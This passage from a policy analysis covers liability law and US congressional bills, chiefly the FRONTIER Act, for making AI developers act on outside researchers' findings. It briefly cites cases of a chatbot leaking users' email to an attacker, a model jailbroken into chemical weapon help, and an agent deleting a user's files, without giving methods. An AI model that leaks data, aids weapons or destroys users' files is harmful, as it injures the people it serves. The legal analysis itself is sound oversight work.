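This reply works better when the fault is easy to find. At the error rate in VOTING, a developer that asked the chatbot just ten questions in Spanish would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one false answer, so it could hardly argue that it shouldn't have been expected to notice. But if a fault appears in one conversation out of 1,000, a developer that runs 100 tests will miss it about nine times in ten. Proving that a reasonable company would have found such a fault is much harder, and the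 victim has to do it without the test results that the company chose not to produce. A developer can therefore still benefit from staying ignorant of rare faults, which outside testers are particularly useful for finding.

The EU's strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid learning about defects, because a company can be liable for a defect it didn't know about. It can escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, whatever its own staff knew. A published study of the fault would therefore count against the company even if nobody there had read it.

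US evidence law removes one reason for a company to leave a fault unrepaired. In federal court, a victim generally cannot use a repair made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent. The original warning remains admissible, however, so the rule does more to protect companies that make repairs after an injury than to encourage them to act on warnings beforehand.

Lawyers disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law has an important but secondary role, and that regulation would be the better choice if society could have only one. Weil replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. His argument is strong for injuries that courts compensate, but weaker when a fault harms democracy or causes a small loss to each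 of a million people, because developers can ignore those harms even under a well-run liability system.

### Who could sue over VOTING and EMAIL

The researchers who found these faults were not injured, so they have no claim for the faults themselves under US negligence law or the EU Directive. Their evidence can support a claim only if someone else is harmed.

| Person | US negligence | EU Directive |
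|---|---|---|
| Voter who misses an election because of the chatbot | Probably no claim | No claim |
| User whose private email leaks, with no further harm | Usually no claim | No claim |
| User whose personal files the agent deletes | Uncertain | Possible claim |
| User whom an attacker finds through the leaked email and injures | Possible claim | Possible claim |

Suppose a Spanish-speaking voter follows the chatbot's false instructions and misses the deadline. She has lost something important, but not her health, property or money. Even Ramakrishnan's broader duty might not help her, since the chatbot's mistake doesn't resemble a crime or an intentional wrong. If the developer had advertised the chatbot as a reliable guide to voting, an attorney general could sue for deception and use the researchers' results as evidence. Without such advertising, the case would be much weaker.

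For EMAIL, the outcome depends on what the attacker does next. A user who is only embarrassed by the leak would have to rely on privacy or contract law. If the leaked email contains her address and a stalker uses it to find and injure her, negligence law covers that kind of injury. The developer would blame the stalker, but she could answer that the researcher had warned the developer about this attack. In the EU, a third party's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

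## Bills in the US Congress that would let officials order corrections

A court can make a careless developer pay damages, but usually only after a fault has injured someone. As of December 2026, no general federal statute requires AI developers to act on outside findings before an injury occurs. An executive order from June set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed going further, and some of their plans would let officials block a model or order a correction.

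### How far each proposal has got

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. In July, after seven weeks of feedback, they turned part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three senators are negotiating another bill: majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks.

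Two more House plans appeared on 19 November. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the other plan, the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal | What its sponsors have published | Latest reported step |
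|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | 269-page discussion draft | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Full text in July, summary of an update in November | Sent to two House committees on 23 July |
| Senate draft | No text | Negotiations in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Released on 19 November |

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to the committees. Cruz, having cancelled an earlier session, said that month that his committee might take up the Senate bill. None of the four proposals had become law by 5 December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation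 might take a while.

### Who would test the developers

The June draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside checking and uses the same compute threshold as the state frontier laws.

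| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past 36 months | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who checks it | An independent auditor, every year | The auditor, plus a licensed verifier at least every six months |
| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |

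What the verifier checks matters more for outside findings. An auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its promises, as in Illinois, can do little about a weak promise. The FRONTIER Act sets a standard for "good enough", but it is loose, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could admit that a jailbreak works and argue that the model's value to medicine outweighs the danger.

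The developer would choose its verifier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license verifiers and could revoke a licence if models that a verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. That risk would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but the bill would make them immune from victims' lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

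The senators have not decided who would run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's earlier Senate bill, introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy run them. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testers wouldn't depend on developers for fees, but the department would need enough specialists to avoid delaying releases.

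### Who would receive the results

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's report would start a short exchange between the verifier, the developer and the Under Secretary:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists any corrective actions the developer needs to take.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out those actions.
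3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted version of the report.

This duty to explain is stronger than the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. X could refuse its auditor's advice in 2024 because nobody had to approve its reasons. Under the bill, the verifier would judge the developer's answer, and a federal official would see the judgement.

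However, the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the corrective actions. A developer that honestly described a plan the verifier considered inadequate would seem to have met the reporting duty. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and these might require developers to act. But only verifiers hold licences, so a developer could argue that the phrase concerns verifiers.

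### When officials could order a correction

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". "Catastrophic" means much the same as it does in the state frontier laws.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. Breaking an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to prison.

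An order can restrict a model based on "specified safeguards", and must describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary could therefore forbid a company to offer a model until it blocks a particular jailbreak. This would in effect let the Secretary order a correction, but only in an emergency.

For less urgent faults, the US attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply with the bill's transparency rules, which require developers to follow their own frameworks. State attorneys general could do the same if they had opted in to receive incident reports. The penalty provisions in the state frontier laws provide for fines but not for court orders to comply. Under the bill, a court could enforce a developer's promise to repair reported jailbreaks within 30 days, but it could not impose a deadline that was missing from both the framework and the federal rules.

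Stan reports that the Senate draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Officials could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The extent of the government's power was still under discussion in September. If that power ended at release, it would be of little use to most outside testers, who can usually test a model only after it is released.

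The SAFE AI Act appears to offer the most direct power, since federal officials could order corrections while stricter state laws stayed in force. But its sponsors have released only an outline. The final text would have to specify how much evidence officials need before ordering a correction, and whether they could order one for faults like VOTING that threaten no catastrophe.

### What would happen to state laws

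The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people use models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from overriding them.

The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. It covers transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but only for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the override targets the same three state laws. The override would not affect New York City's bias audits, state laws that protect minors, or general laws that don't single out AI developers.

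State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that broke a promise in its framework for 60 days could owe up to $60 million. California caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, however long the violation lasts.

The July text also leaves a gap between state and federal rules. Its override of state law would take effect immediately, but developers would have at least a year to adopt their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, while the federal duty might not begin until March 2028. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

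### WEAPONS and VOTING under the proposals

None of the proposals is known to give a member of the public a right to a response.

| Proposal | Right to a response? | What could happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | None reported | An auditor might take up WEAPONS |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | A verifier could make the developer answer about WEAPONS |
| Senate draft | None reported | Officials might block a model over WEAPONS |
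| SAFE AI Act | None reported | Officials might order a correction |

Suppose the model in WEAPONS belongs to a very large developer and gives detailed help with a chemical weapon, and the developer ignores the researcher's email. The FRONTIER Act would create a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. The bill defines these incidents more broadly than the states do. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was injured, so the Hugging Face hack might have qualified.

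WEAPONS probably still wouldn't qualify, because the researcher tricked the model and the developer never lost control of it. As in the three states, officials wouldn't have to review a report from the public anyway.

The researcher would do better to write to the verifier. If "new information" convinces the verifier that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the verifier must send a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to answer the verifier, and 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion on it. All of this could happen within 28 days of the verifier's decision. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the verifier doesn't have to read the researcher's email, and neither the verifier nor the developer has to tell the researcher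 what happened.

The FRONTIER Act's verification and emergency powers don't cover VOTING, because false voting instructions don't threaten a catastrophe as the bill defines it. The duty of care in the Senate draft reportedly has the same limit.

### Arguments about a power to order corrections

Supporters say companies have shown they can't be trusted to set their own safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute made this argument to Senate leaders in September. They cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Trahan argues that Congress must act before the next major incident, according to Capitol Releases.

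A federal order could also be faster and more uniform than action by individual states. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would apply to the developer's affiliates and normally to modified versions of the model, so a company couldn't avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

The main objection is that officials will sometimes be wrong. An order based on a careless test could shut down a model that thousands of businesses use. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one.

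An administration could also use the power to punish a company it disliked. The bill gives the final decision to the Secretary, a political appointee, who must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement. Written findings, expiry dates and notice to Congress would make abuse harder to hide. The bill also prevents the president and other federal officials from restricting a model in any other way because of imminent catastrophic risk.

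This last safeguard becomes a drawback if the Secretary refuses to act. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule is open to a milder version of the same criticism.

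Obernolte, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has stressed that regulation must not undermine American innovation. Suspending a popular model would be expensive, which is a good reason to reserve that power for emergencies, but expense is a weaker argument against smaller orders. If an official wrongly ordered a developer to reproduce a reported jailbreak and explain its decision within two weeks, the developer would lose a few days of staff time. The July text gives officials no clear power to make such an order based on an outsider's report.

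### Arguments about overriding state laws

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, many AI companies also want to avoid complying with different rules in each state, and Trump administration officials think overriding state rules would help innovation.

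Opponents come from both parties. Rep. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal override a "non-starter". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

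The patchwork argument is fairly weak for frontier laws, since the three existing ones are so similar. States have also improved on one another's laws, as Illinois did with its audits. A permanent federal override would stop the next state from adding a duty to answer outside reports about catastrophic risks.

The case for overriding state laws is stronger if Congress offers something the states lack, such as licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, signed the September letter asking Congress to preserve states' right to go further, but it also supports the FRONTIER Act. Some critics of an override may therefore accept a narrow one in exchange for strong federal powers. But Congress could create those powers without overriding state laws, as the SAFE AI Act apparently would.
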